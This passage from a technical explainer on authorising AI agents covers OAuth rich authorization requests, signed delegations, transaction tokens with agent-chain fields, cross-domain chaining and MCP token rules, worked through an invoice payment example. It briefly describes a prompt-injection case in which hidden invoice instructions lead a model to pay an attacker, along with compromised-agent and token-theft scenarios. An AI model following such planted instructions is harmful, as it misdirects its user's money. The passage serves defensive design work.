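The intersection also gives little protection when the user's own rights are broad enough to cause the harm. Suppose an invoice contains hidden instructions to pay a different account, and the model follows them. If Alice delegated "payments" in general, the agent can send up to €10,000 to the attacker, because Alice could have sent that much herself. Preventing this requires a much narrower statement of what she delegated.

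### Stating the task precisely

An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label such as "payments", which has no place for an invoice number or an amount. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, an IETF standard from 2023, add a structured field called "authorization_details". Permission to pay invoice 4471, at most €1,200, could look like this:

```
"authorization_details": [{
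  "type": "invoice_payment",
  "actions": ["pay"],
  "invoice": "4471",
  "payee": "supplier-88",
  "maximumAmount": {
    "currency": "EUR",
    "amount": "1200.00"
  }
}]
```

The standard requires "type", which determines what other fields the object may contain. It also defines several common fields, such as "actions", and the company would define any others. The server must refuse a request with an unknown type or field. A developer who misspells "maximumAmount" therefore gets an error instead of a token with no limit.

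The assistant sends these details when it asks for authorisation, and the server shows them to Alice for consent. She can also fill in missing details, such as which company account to pay from. The server then puts the approved details in the token, and the payment service checks the payment against them. If the request passes through Alice's browser, someone could alter it, so the assistant should sign it or send it directly to the server.

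With this token, the payment service would refuse to pay €120,000. But the token's limit could itself be wrong. If the assistant copied the document agent's misreading into the request, the server would ask Alice to approve €120,000. Even if she didn't notice, her own €10,000 limit would stop the payment, but a smaller error could get through. It would be safer for the server to take the amount from the system where someone approved the invoice.

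A maximum amount doesn't prevent a duplicate payment after a retry either, so the payment service has to record that it has already paid invoice 4471.

Lodderstedt and colleagues provide no standard way to determine whether one set of details is narrower than another. Permission to write a file may include permission to read it in one system but not in another. General-purpose software therefore can't calculate the intersection for every type, and developers have to write comparison rules for each. These rules are easy to write for payments (same invoice, same payee, no larger amount) but much harder for "the customer records relevant to this complaint".

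### A delegation that the user signs

In token exchange, the authorisation server vouches that Alice delegated something to the assistant. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the user sign the delegation as well. Their design builds on OpenID Connect, the login layer that works on top of OAuth, and uses three tokens:

- **User ID token:** the login provider issues and signs it to identify Alice, as in an ordinary login.
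- **Agent ID token:** it identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits.
- **Delegation token:** Alice signs it. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a cryptographic fingerprint of each, and specifies what the agent may do and when the permission expires.

A service checks that all three match before it grants access. Alice's signature is stronger evidence that she agreed to the delegation than a server's record of her consent. But she needs a signing key and software that protects it and clearly shows her what she is signing. If that software signs whatever the assistant proposes, the signature adds little evidence that she agreed.

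The agent ID token can also prevent errors unrelated to permission. South and colleagues describe a text-only medical agent that logs in with a physician's ordinary credentials. The patient's record includes a specialist's video assessment, which the agent can't process, and the physician overlooks the agent's standard warning that it didn't use all the information. If the agent had logged in with a token that listed this limitation, the records system could have prompted a person to review the video.

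South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which limits an agent's actions, such as "draft a financial report", from resource scoping, which limits the files, tools and services it can use. They recommend building on resource limits written in a formal language, because conventional software can enforce them even when someone has tricked the model. A user could write "read and write the projectAlpha folders, but not the financial ones", a language model would translate this into formal rules, and the user would review the rules. South and colleagues leave testing the reliability of that translation to future work.

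Resource limits alone would not be enough for Alice. The payment agent needs access to the payment service whichever invoice it pays, so the limit to invoice 4471 has to come from a description of the task. Rich Authorization Requests can express that limit in a form the payment service can check.

### Making "act" mean the same thing everywhere

Token exchange defines "act", but other ways of issuing OAuth tokens don't define how to use it. McGuinness's draft describes the resulting inconsistency. Some systems put a person in "sub" and others put a service account or an AI agent there, with no standard label to distinguish them. Many omit "act" and infer the actor from the OAuth client identifier, which fails when several agents share one registration. If Alice's assistant, document agent and payment agent are all registered as "finance-app", the identifier can't show which one is acting.

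The draft keeps the three roles separate. The client identifier refers to the registration, "sub" to the party whose authority the request uses, and "act" to the party using that authority. An actor entry must contain an "iss" value identifying the system in which the actor's name is defined, since two companies could each have an agent called "assistant". It should also include a type, such as "ai_agent" or "service".

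A server that adds an actor to the chain must keep the earlier entries unchanged. If the chain becomes longer than the server accepts, the server must refuse the request instead of dropping entries. McGuinness recommends support for at least four levels when chains cross organisations.

McGuinness's March version let each entry in the actor history include information about that actor's key, mainly for audit. The April version dropped this standard field and left stronger evidence about earlier actors to separate extensions. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli, 2026) proposes such an extension, with "declared" and "verified" chains that can disclose all or some of the actors.

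A consistent format would help the payment service read tokens from different issuers, but the draft by design leaves each company to decide whether a particular agent may act for a particular person. The draft also has little formal standing. McGuinness submitted version 00 as an individual on 30 April 2026, and it expired on 1 November.

### An agent that runs when nobody is there

Suppose Alice wants the assistant to pay the cleaning company at 6 a.m. on the first of every month. By then her login has expired, so the assistant has no current subject token to exchange.

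The company could set up a standing delegation. In token exchange, a server doesn't normally issue a refresh token, which is a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens, but Jones and colleagues allow one when a program needs access while the user is absent. The new tokens would still identify Alice as the subject, which is accurate because she authorised the recurring payment. McGuinness likewise accepts a recorded consent or a grant registered in advance as a basis for "act". The delegation should have an end date, and the server should check Alice's rights at each renewal in case she has changed jobs.

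When work belongs to the company, such as paying all approved invoices every Friday, the agent can use the client credentials grant and act on its own authority. The token's "sub" claim then identifies the agent, and there is no "act" claim because nobody delegated anything. If the token named Alice because she once configured the schedule, she would appear responsible for payments she never saw.

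But without a user or a delegation, only the agent's own rights remain in the intersection. The payment agent's €150,000 limit was tolerable because Alice's rights and the delegated task always reduced it, and neither applies to the Friday job. That job should have a separate identity with a much lower limit. Rich Authorization Requests can also help, because the server checks the requested details against its policy for the agent. That policy could allow only payments of up to €2,000 each to listed suppliers.

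Some long-running tasks need a person only occasionally. South describes an agent that spends weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits, and then needs approval for a signing bonus above the normal limit. The agent can ask for approval through the authorisation server using Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard. The approver receives a description of the action on their own device while the agent continues with other steps. South warns that an agent with a lasting identity is a valuable target, since an attacker who takes it over could use it across several systems for a long time.

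### An agent that serves several people

When Alice and Ben use the same payment agent, a separate exchange for each request keeps their access rights separate. The problem is harder when several people see the same answer. South describes a chief financial officer (CFO) whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can read salary data because the CFO can, so it may reveal salaries to everyone in the channel. The token is valid and correctly identifies both the CFO and the agent, but it has no information about who will read the output.

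One solution is to extend the intersection to the whole audience. If Alice, Ben and the CFO are in the channel, the agent may use only information that all three can see. This is safe but restrictive. Adding one intern to a channel of senior managers could make the agent far less useful. The agent could instead post an answer that everyone may see and send the rest privately to the person who asked. South found no widely used protocol for shared agents of this kind, and noted that finer-grained access rules can help but are complicated to implement.

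The agent's memory makes this harder still. If the agent stored a salary figure while working for the CFO, it could repeat the figure to Ben a week later without making a new request that a service could refuse. The company would have to keep a separate memory for each user, or label stored information with the people who may see it.

Ibrahim and Li also describe group delegation, in which an agent may act only if several people approve, such as two out of three managers. That would suit a large payment that needs two signatures, but it wouldn't stop the agent from posting salaries in the chat.

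## How is context carried between steps inside one organisation?

With token exchange, the payment agent can send the payment service a token that identifies both Alice and the agents. The payment service may then call a fraud check, a ledger and a connector that sends the money to the bank, and each needs the same information. The company could run another exchange before every call, but each exchange adds a request to the authorisation server, and token exchange defines no entry that marks the resulting tokens as parts of one payment. Developers may take a shortcut and either forward the incoming token or let every service log in as itself.

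### Why the shortcuts fail

Suppose Alice's assistant calls the finance systems with an access token that lasts an hour and permits "payments". If every program forwards it, the fraud check, the ledger and the bank connector all receive a working copy. An attacker who controls any one of them can request other payments in Alice's name until the token expires. *Authentication and authorization in microservice-based systems* (2020), a survey of design patterns, calls this practice "highly insecure" because the token may leak. It adds that every internal service must then understand every type of credential the company accepts from outside, including login cookies. Binding the token to a key that only the assistant holds would prevent a thief from using it, but the programs that receive forwarded copies couldn't use them either.

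Giving each service its own login removes that risk, but the next service can no longer tell that the request came from Alice. Tapis, a platform that runs computing jobs for researchers, had this problem. According to *A Decentralized Authorization and Security Framework for Distributed Research Workflows* (2023), when a user asks its Jobs service to run an application, Jobs calls another service, Systems, with a token that identifies only Jobs. Systems needs to know who the user is to check permissions, so the developers added two headers for the user's name and organisation. Tapis rejects any request in which a user sets these headers directly.

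That keeps outsiders from posing as someone else, but Systems still relies on Jobs to fill in the right name. Workload identity doesn't solve this. SGNL (2024), a security company that helped develop the standard described below, points out that an insider or malicious code can make internal calls that look like genuine user requests, even if every program has a valid SPIFFE identity. The services need a statement about the request that they can all verify but not alter.

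### How a transaction token travels

A transaction token is a short-lived signed token that carries one request's context through the services that handle it. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026) define it in *Transaction Tokens*, a draft by the IETF's OAuth working group that reached version 11 on 30 July. Suppose the payment agent and the other finance programs sit behind a gateway, and the assistant holds an access token for that gateway. Alice's payment would then go as follows.

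1. The assistant calls the gateway with its access token and asks it to pay invoice 4471. The gateway authenticates the request in the usual way.
2. The gateway contacts the transaction token service, the one service in the trust domain that issues these tokens. It sends the access token, the name of the trust domain and the purpose of the request. It can add the request's details and circumstances. The two programs authenticate each other, so that the gateway doesn't hand Alice's access token to an impostor.
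3. The token service checks that the gateway may request this kind of token, and that the purpose doesn't exceed what the access token permits. If it cannot determine what the access token permits, it must refuse. Otherwise it signs a transaction token and returns it.
4. The gateway calls the payment agent with the transaction token. The access token goes no further.
5. The payment agent validates the transaction token and sends it unchanged to the payment service, which does the same when it calls the ledger and the bank connector.

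The token could look like this:

```
{
  "iat": 1796469900,
  "exp": 1796470080,
  "aud": "company.example",
  "txn": "7f3a-90c2",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "invoice.read invoice.pay",
  "req_wl": "finance-gateway",
  "tctx": {
    "invoice": "4471",
    "payee": "supplier-88",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "amount": "1200.00"
  },
  "rctx": {
    "req_ip": "10.20.0.15"
  }
}
```

"iat" is the time of issue, so this token lasts three minutes. The other claims have these meanings:

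| Claim | Meaning | What the payment service should do |
|---|---|---|
| txn | A unique identifier for this transaction | Record it, and refuse a repeat where possible |
| sub | The principal whose authority the request uses | Check that Alice may make this payment |
| aud | The trust domain in which the token is valid | Refuse a token from any other domain |
| scope | The purpose of the transaction, as narrowly as possible | Refuse any action outside it |
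| tctx | Transaction context: details that should stay the same along the chain | Compare them with the request |
| rctx | Request context: circumstances such as the caller's network address | Apply any rules about location or login method |
| req_wl | Requesting workload: the program that asked for the token | Refuse if that program has no business starting payments |

Tulshibagwale and colleagues require a service to make only three of these checks, on the signature, the trust domain and the expiry time. The company decides how the service uses the rest. A payment service could therefore comply with the draft and still pay €9,000 when a request for that amount arrives with a token for €1,200.

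The "tctx" claim is also only recommended. *OAuth Transaction Tokens Best Current Practice* (Raut, 2026), a guide for companies that deploy these tokens, tells the token service to leave out an optional field that it cannot build and issue the token anyway. That may be reasonable for a customer's preferred language, but if the amount is missing, a payment service has to refuse the request rather than assume there is no limit.

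A transaction token doesn't authenticate the program that sends it, and the draft forbids using it that way. It travels in its own header, separate from the caller's credentials. The payment service needs the payment agent's certificate to identify the caller and the transaction token to establish what Alice asked for. Donno and colleagues' healthcare example required the same two checks.

The signature protects the amount from changes, but not from an earlier misreading by the document agent. The draft lets the token service compute the contents of "tctx" itself, so the service could look up invoice 4471 and insert the approved €1,200. kontxt (2026), an open-source implementation aimed at agents, gives a similar example in which the token service checks whether a dataset is public before signing.

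### Trying to change the amount

Suppose an attacker takes over the payment agent and wants it to pay €9,000 for invoice 4471. Alice's limit is €10,000, so checking her rights alone would not stop the payment.

If the attacker edits the token, the signature no longer matches and the payment service refuses it. The attacker can also leave the token unchanged and request €9,000. The payment service will refuse that request if someone has written code to compare it with "tctx", which contains €1,200. Tokenetes, another open-source implementation, denies such calls automatically. Checking the request against "tctx" closes the gap that DPoP leaves in the body of a request.

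The payment agent can also ask the token service for a replacement token. A replacement may narrow what the original permitted or add details to it, but must not permit more, so the token service has to refuse a request for €9,000. The correct response is less clear if the attacker asks for a different payee. A token for supplier 12 permits neither more nor less than one for supplier 88, and the draft has no general rule for comparing such values. The company has to write a rule for each field, as it does for Rich Authorization Requests.

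The last route is to start a new transaction. A program that runs scheduled work has no incoming token, so the draft lets it name the user it wants to act for in a statement it signed itself, or even in unsigned data. An attacker could name Alice and enter €9,000. Only the token service's policy on which programs may request which tokens would prevent this. Tulshibagwale and colleagues leave that policy to each company, though they suggest that a gateway might be allowed a token containing an amount when a service further down the chain might not. Alice's company should let the payment agent replace tokens but not start payments, which is another reason to give the unattended Friday job its own identity.

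All this assumes the gateway has not been compromised. An attacker who controls it can wait for Alice's next request and give the token service any description of it that her access token permits. Looking up the invoice independently would catch a false amount in this case too.

### Adding the agents

The token above identifies Alice and the gateway. The payment service cannot tell from it that an AI agent was involved. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, proposes a claim called "agentic_ctx" to fill this gap. Version 03 of the proposal, from October, defines four main fields:

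- **originator:** the agent that started the transaction.
- **proximate_agent:** the nearest agent, meaning the one whose request led to the current token.
- **hop_count:** the number of agents so far, starting at 1.
- **min_assurance_level:** the lowest trust rating of any agent in the chain. This field is optional, and each company defines its own scale.

The token service checks whether a caller is an agent by looking up its OAuth client identifier in a registry, so it cannot distinguish between agents that share one registration. When it identifies an agent, it fills in the new claim. It also copies the "act" claim from the access token, if there is one.

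When the payment agent receives a token and wants to call the payment service, it should first exchange the token for a replacement. Suppose the company rates the assistant "medium", because it reads email from outsiders, and the payment agent "high". The exchange would change the token like this:

| Field | Before the payment agent joins | After | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| txn | 7f3a-90c2 | 7f3a-90c2 | Fixed |
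| sub | alice | alice | Fixed |
| aud | company.example | company.example | Fixed |
| act | assistant | assistant | Fixed |
| originator | assistant | assistant | Fixed |
| tctx | Invoice 4471, €1,200 | Invoice 4471, €1,200 | May gain details, may never permit more |
| scope | invoice.read invoice.pay | invoice.pay | Can only narrow |
| min_assurance_level | medium | medium | Can only fall |
| proximate_agent | assistant | payment-agent | Updated |
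| hop_count | 1 | 2 | Rises by one |
| req_wl | finance-gateway | finance-gateway,payment-agent | Extended |

The payment service can now apply rules about the whole chain. It could refuse payments that passed through more than three agents, or require a rating of at least "medium" for anything above €1,000. Because the rating can't rise, an agent with a low rating gains nothing by sending its request through one with a high rating, a trick Raut calls identity laundering. The token service must also refuse to issue a replacement token once the hop count passes the company's limit, which stops agents that keep calling one another in a loop.

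If the payment service needs more information about an agent, such as its software version, it queries the registry. Raut keeps such facts out of the token because they can change after the token is issued. But anyone who can edit the registry can raise an agent's rating, so the registry needs as much protection as the token service.

Token exchange puts the current actor outermost in the "act" claim, but in Raut's design "act" never changes, so it still identifies the assistant when the payment agent is calling. A service can tell the two kinds of token apart by a type marker in the header, but a shared library that reads "act" the same way in both would record the wrong agent as the caller.

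### Rebuilding the chain afterwards

Suppose the payment agent hands the job to a scheduling agent, which picks a payment date and calls the payment service. Both agents replace the token. In the final token, "agentic_ctx" records the assistant as originator, the scheduling agent as nearest agent, and a hop count of 3. The payment agent no longer appears in "agentic_ctx", and in a chain of six agents, four would be missing.

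Raut therefore relies on a log at the token service, which takes part in every exchange. For invoice 4471 the main entries would be:

| Time | Transaction | Agent | Request | Hop count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:03 | 7f3a-90c2 | assistant | New token | 1 |
| 09:14:09 | 7f3a-90c2 | payment-agent | Replacement | 2 |
| 09:14:21 | 7f3a-90c2 | scheduling-agent | Replacement | 3 |

The log should also include any session identifiers that agents supply, so that the team running an agent can find the matching entry in its own records. Nobody verifies these identifiers, so services must not base access decisions on them.

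If the money goes out on the wrong date, an investigator without this log could still learn from the payment service's records that the request used Alice's authority, that the assistant started it, and that the scheduling agent was the last to replace the token. The records would also show which invoice and amount the token covered. The investigator could also search every other service's logs for "7f3a-90c2". But "agentic_ctx" would not show which agent came in between, when it joined, or which agent had lowered the chain's trust rating. An agent that obtained a token and then called only services that keep no logs would not appear in any of these records.

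Under Raut's rules, "req_wl" grows each time a token is replaced, so it would list the programs that requested tokens. Raut therefore somewhat overstates the problem in describing the intermediate agents as invisible in any single token. However, Raut relies on the base draft for the list's comma-separated format, and version 11 of that draft defines "req_wl" as one string that identifies the requesting program. Version 11 requires a replacement token to preserve the chain of requesting programs but doesn't specify how. Until the two drafts agree, an investigator can't count on finding the list. Even if it were there, it would not show times, ratings or which of the programs were agents.

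The log records token requests but not what the agents did with the tokens, so a full account of the data they reached also requires the services' logs. The listed fields also can't always show which agent called which. If the payment agent calls a scheduling agent and a currency agent at the same time, both get a hop count of 3 under the same transaction. If one of them then calls a fourth agent, the log doesn't show which one made the call.

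Recording a fingerprint of the incoming token in each entry would settle this. The base draft already allows services to log a fingerprint, but it forbids logging complete tokens because anyone who read the log could reuse them.

A misread invoice could be harder to trace than a missing agent. The assistant has the document agent read the invoice before it requests the payment, so if it goes through the gateway both times, the reading and the payment are separate transactions with different identifiers. The log for the payment, "7f3a-90c2", would not include the document agent. The assistant's session identifier might connect the two transactions, but it is optional and unverified. The persistent log is also only recommended, so a company can adopt the new claim without keeping a central record.

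### Where the design is weak

Transaction tokens work inside one trust domain. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival protocol, describes them as well suited to that setting but notes that they don't cover delegation between domains that share no authorisation server. The base draft refers to a separate specification for requests that leave the domain.

The token works almost anywhere within the domain, because "aud" covers the whole domain instead of one service. An attacker who controls the ledger could present Alice's token to the payment service. Dmitry (2026), a reviewer on the working group's mailing list, asked about narrowing tokens to particular target services when the group called for final comments on version 08. Version 11 still requires "aud" to identify the trust domain, and a replacement token can't change that value.

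Anyone who obtains the token can also use it again until it expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of minutes at most. Its own example lasts six minutes, Raut's deployment guide advises less than five, and kontxt uses about 15 seconds. A service can refuse any "txn" value it has already received, but this is difficult if several copies of the service share no memory. It can also block an agent's legitimate calls. If the scheduling agent asks the payment service for a list of payment dates and then submits the payment, both calls have the same identifier and the service would refuse the second. The service should therefore apply this check only to the payment itself. A retry that starts a new transaction gets a new identifier, so the check doesn't replace a record of paid invoices.

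Every trust domain has one logical token service. A company can run several copies of it, but each copy can issue valid tokens for the whole domain. Someone who stole the signing key could create a token for any user and any amount. If the service goes down, no new transactions can start. Ordinary programs can finish requests already in progress because they verify tokens themselves, but agents that need a replacement token must stop or continue with an outdated one.

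An agent may also skip replacement because of a bug or to save time. If the payment agent forwards the token it received, the token still lists "assistant" as the nearest agent and a hop count of 1 when it reaches the payment service. Raut warns that the hop count is then only a minimum. The trust rating is worse affected, because the chain's rating stays too high when a low-rated agent skips replacement. Raut requires replacement in companies whose rules depend on these fields. The payment service could partly enforce this by checking the caller's certificate. If the certificate belongs to a registered agent that isn't the nearest agent in the token, that agent has skipped replacement. The check fails if an ordinary program forwards the call, because the certificate is then that program's.

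"tctx" is most useful when the gateway knows the details at the start, as it does for invoice 4471. If Alice asks the assistant to "deal with the overdue invoices", and the assistant passes that on, there is no invoice number or amount to sign yet. The payment agent could add them later through a replacement token, which the draft allows, but the agent would then be supplying the figures meant to limit it. It would be safer to make each payment a separate transaction and have the token service look up the details. Work that waits in a queue for hours needs further arrangements, because the token expires long before the work resumes.

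### Deployments and costs

The base draft is close to completion but is not yet a standard. The working group's last call for comments, announced by the IETF (2026), covered version 08 and ended on 10 April. Three more versions followed. The group has since recorded consensus on the draft, and planned to submit it in December 2026 to the committee that approves IETF standards. The agent extension is an individual proposal that no working group has adopted, and it is still changing. The "actor" and "principal" fields in Raut's April version are gone from the October version.

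Several projects implement the base draft. IETF meeting slides by its authors list Tokenetes and Keycloak, a widely used login server. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure projects, accepted Tokenetes at its entry level in January 2025 and counts 52 contributors from 27 organisations. Another implementation, kontxt, is at version 0.0.1. Agnihotri (2026), in *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status*, reports on authgent, another open-source server that issues the tokens.

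These implementations don't all follow the same version. The Janssen Project, which makes an open-source login server, still documents the "scope" and "tctx" fields under their older names, "purp" and "azd". A payment service that looks for the amount in "tctx" would not find it in a Janssen token.

The best evidence of large-scale use is Raut's deployment guide. Raut works at Amazon and says the advice comes from production systems with hundreds of internal services, but doesn't name the systems. Much of the advice concerns ordinary programming errors. In the most serious, a program handling many requests at once attaches one user's token to another user's request. If the payment agent attached Alice's token to Ben's request, every signature would be valid and the call might well succeed. Raut recommends storing each token with its own request and testing for this error under heavy load.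 Tokens also get lost when a program passes work to another thread, and Raut warns that services can't rely on tokens for access decisions until every call in a chain carries one.

Companies therefore introduce the checks gradually. Raut suggests starting with a "shadow" mode that validates tokens but only logs failures, then requiring that a token be present, and finally rejecting any request whose token is missing or invalid. Until that last stage, the tokens provide records but little protection. Raut also wants an emergency switch that turns off token forwarding and lets requests proceed without tokens. He advises most services to offer reduced functions when a token is missing, which is the graceful degradation that caused trouble on Tallam's platform. Raut accepts that services with highly sensitive data may refuse such requests, and a payment service should refuse them too.

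The guide limits tokens to 4 KB, because common web servers cap the size of headers, but gives no figures for delay. The nearest published measurement is for a different design. *Token-based identity management in the distributed cloud* (2024) compares a check at the gateway with an arrangement in which each service consults a central policy engine. Refusing an unauthorised request took about 10 milliseconds with the gateway check and about 30 with the central policy engine. A request refused at the gateway skips all the later steps, so the difference is a poor guide to the delay for requests that succeed.

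In the base design, one call to the token service covers a whole transaction, and each service verifies the signature with keys it has already stored. The agent extension adds a call for every further agent, so a chain of five agents needs five calls. The extra milliseconds would probably hardly matter for agents that wait a second or more for each model response. But the payment fails if the token service is down for any of those calls.

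## How is context carried into another organisation's systems?

Suppose Alice's company replaces its own payment service with an outside provider. The assistant and the payment agent stay inside the company, but the request to pay invoice 4471 now has to enter a trust domain the company doesn't control. If the payment agent simply attaches its transaction token to the request, the provider should refuse it.

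### Why an internal token has no force outside

The token's audience is "company.example", so it is valid only there. The provider has no reason to trust the key that signed it, because anyone can generate a key and sign a token that names Alice. Even if the token is genuine, "alice" may match no account at the provider, or may match an Alice who works for another customer. The token would also disclose details that the provider doesn't need, such as the names of internal programs.

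| What the provider must establish | What it can check |
|---|---|
| Alice's company made the statement | The signature, against a public key that the provider already associates with the company |
| The statement is meant for the provider | The "aud" claim |
| Who Alice is | A match between the company's identifier for her and an account at the provider |
| What she allowed | The scope or authorisation details, if both companies define them in the same way |
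| Which program is calling | That program's own login at the provider |
| The statement is fresh | Its expiry time, and a record of statements already used |

The first check works only if the two companies have already made an arrangement, usually by exchanging public keys.

### One exchange at home, one abroad

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) combines token exchange with an older OAuth standard for requesting a token by presenting a signed statement. The payment agent would proceed as follows.

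1. It finds the provider's authorisation server, either from a fixed setting or from a description that the payment service publishes.
2. It sends the token it holds to its own company's authorisation server, and asks for a grant addressed to the provider's authorisation server.
3. The company's server checks the request against its policy, decides what the provider needs to know, and signs the grant.
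4. The payment agent presents the grant to the provider's authorisation server.
5. That server verifies the signature and the audience, and works out which of its accounts belongs to Alice. It must refuse if it can't identify her. Otherwise it applies its own policy and issues its own access token.
6. The payment agent calls the payment service with the access token.

The grant might look like this:

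```
{
  "iss": "company-login-server",
  "aud": "provider-login-server",
  "sub": "alice@company.example",
  "iat": 1796469960,
  "exp": 1796470020,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "invoice_payment",
    "actions": ["pay"],
    "invoice": "4471",
    "payee": "supplier-88",
    "maximumAmount": {
      "currency": "EUR",
      "amount": "1200.00"
    }
  }]
}
```

The payment service still reads only tokens from its own authorisation server, never tokens from Alice's company, so the provider can add or drop a customer company without changing the service.

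Either server may rewrite the claims. If the provider knows Alice as "customer-311-alice", for example, one of the servers has to substitute that identifier. The company's server can also leave claims out. In Schwenkschuster and colleagues' example, a bank holds a customer's account type and transaction limit but passes only the limit to a payment gateway. Schwenkschuster and colleagues don't define a format for the rewritten claims, so the companies have to agree on what each one means. If Alice's company thinks "maximumAmount" includes the transfer fee and the provider thinks it doesn't, the limit will be wrong even though all the signatures are valid.

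*OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes a proposed profile in which the payment agent sends the transaction token for a payment already under way to its own authorisation server. The server strips out the internal details and puts the rest in a grant, and the transaction token never leaves the company.

The grant is a bearer token by default, so a thief who copies it could exchange it. Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest giving it a short lifetime (60 seconds in their example), allowing only one use, and requiring the caller to log in to the provider's server. They also recommend naming only one authorisation server in "aud". If the grant named two servers, the provider could take it to the other company and pose as Alice's agent there.

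They advise the provider not to issue a refresh token, because the agent could use it to keep renewing its access after Alice had logged out or lost her rights at her own company. Without one, the agent must get a new grant from its own company's server when the old grant expires.

If a provider doesn't want to register every agent at every customer, the company's authorisation server can make both exchanges and pass the access token to the agent. This makes it harder to bind the token to the agent's key, because the company's server doesn't hold that key. The company's server can instead verify the agent's proof of possession and include the key's fingerprint in the grant. The provider's server then binds the access token to that key.

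### Letting the employer's identity provider decide

Many companies have an identity provider, a central login service. With single sign-on, Alice logs in there once and can then open her wiki, her chat program and the payment provider's website, although a different company runs each of them. When one of those applications needs data from another, however, it normally requests Alice's approval directly through OAuth, and the identity provider has no record of the connection.

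Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, route these connections through the identity provider as well. The pattern also goes by the name Cross App Access. It is a specific version of the two exchanges above. Suppose the assistant calls the payment provider itself:

1. Alice signs in to the assistant through her employer's identity provider, and the assistant receives an ID token for her.
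2. The assistant sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks for a grant for the payment provider, with the scope "payments".
3. The identity provider consults rules that an administrator wrote in advance. These determine whether this agent may act for Alice at this application, and with what scope. It can grant less than the assistant asked for.
4. The assistant logs in to the payment provider's authorisation server and presents the grant, which names the assistant's registration there. If the name and the login don't match, the server must refuse.
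5. The payment provider's server can accept, narrow or reject what the grant offers. If it accepts, it issues an access token.

Alice never sees a consent screen, the page on which a user approves a connection.

| | Alice approves each connection | The identity provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Alice, on the payment provider's page | An administrator, in advance |
| What the employer can see | Nothing, unless the payment provider reports it | Every request for a grant |
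| How the employer ends access | By finding the connection at each application | By refusing new grants |
| What Alice has to do | Read and approve a screen for each connection | Sign in |
| What must exist beforehand | A registration for the agent at the payment provider | That registration, plus single sign-on from the identity provider to both the agent and the payment provider |
| Effect of one bad decision | One person's account at one application | Possibly every employee's account |

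The main argument against consent screens is that people stop reading them. South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply. NIST compares the effect to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to somebody's phone until the person approves one. When agents ask too often, people learn to click "allow" just to keep working. An administrator who decides once for the whole finance department has time to read the request properly. The identity provider can also require a stronger or more recent login before it issues a grant for payments.

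In return, the employer depends more on its identity provider, which has to know how each agent is registered at each outside application and which name each application uses for each employee. If the provider goes down, agents can't obtain new grants. An administrator's rule may also be too broad. "The assistant may make payments for finance staff" isn't limited to invoice 4471, and Alice no longer gets a screen where she could notice a wrong amount. The grant can include structured authorisation details, but they are optional.

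The employer's control is also incomplete. In an example response from Parecki and colleagues, the grant lasts five minutes, but the access token that the outside server issues in return lasts 24 hours. Refusing new grants at noon wouldn't stop a token issued that morning. The agent may also gain access through an ordinary consent screen. In their example of an AI agent using an outside tool, the agent falls back on one if the tool doesn't support this method. An employer that wants the identity provider's decision to be final therefore has to get the payment provider to switch off consent screens for its staff.

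Parecki and colleagues recommend the method only for programs that can keep a credential secret, and recommend that other programs send the user to the consent screen. This restriction probably rules out the method for many agents that run on laptops.

It also suits the first agent in a chain better than later ones. The identity provider must check that the ID token was meant for the program presenting it. Alice signed in to the assistant, so if the assistant hands her ID token to the payment agent, the identity provider has to refuse the payment agent's request. Registering both agents under one name would avoid this, but then nobody outside could tell them apart. The general method suits the payment agent better because it accepts other kinds of token.

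DeCock describes an early draft that would again have a person approve individual payments. The payment service would answer a risky request with a signed description of the operation and require approval. The agent would pass this on unchanged, an authorisation server would ask the right person to approve it, and the agent would retry with a token for exactly that payment. Because the service signs the description, the agent can't show Alice one amount and request another.

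### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

The payment provider may offer its service to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting AI models to tools and data. South judged in October 2025 that MCP was the most widely adopted of these protocols. The first version of MCP had no authentication, and its developers later settled on OAuth 2.1, an update of OAuth that includes later security advice.

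MCP authorisation involves three programs. The MCP client is part of the agent's software and makes the requests. The MCP server offers tools, such as "pay an invoice", and carries out the calls. The authorisation server logs the user in and issues tokens. MCP recommends keeping the two servers separate, so that a company can govern many MCP servers from one login system instead of trusting each server's own code.

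In Parecki and colleagues' AI agent example, the agent calls the tool without a token and receives a refusal with a pointer to a short description of the service. The description names the authorisation server, which publishes the kinds of grant it supports. The agent can then obtain a token without anyone having configured the address by hand.

The June 2025 version of the MCP specification requires a client to name the MCP server it wants to call when it requests a token, and requires the server to reject tokens issued for any other audience. If the server calls another service, it must not pass on the token it received. Authorisation is optional in MCP, however, so these rules protect only the servers that use it.

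An MCP server often has to call another service to do its job, which makes it tempting for developers to forward the token the server received. Suppose a software vendor runs an MCP server called Invoice Tools, which pays invoices by calling the payment provider. The vendor caps each payment at €2,000. The payment agent obtains a token for Invoice Tools, and Invoice Tools forwards that token to the payment provider.

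If the provider checks the audience, it refuses the token and nothing works. Someone therefore loosens the check so that the provider accepts tokens meant for Invoice Tools, and several things go wrong:

- An attacker who finds the token in one of the vendor's logs can send it straight to the provider and request €9,000. The vendor's cap never applies, because the request doesn't pass through the vendor.
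- As with any forwarded token, a break-in at Invoice Tools gives the attacker tokens that work at the provider.
- The provider's log names the payment agent as the caller, since that is what the token contains. An investigator would look for the fault in the wrong company.
- If Invoice Tools has stopped checking audiences too, a thief can send it a token stolen from some other application. Invoice Tools forwards it, and the provider sees a request from a vendor it trusts.

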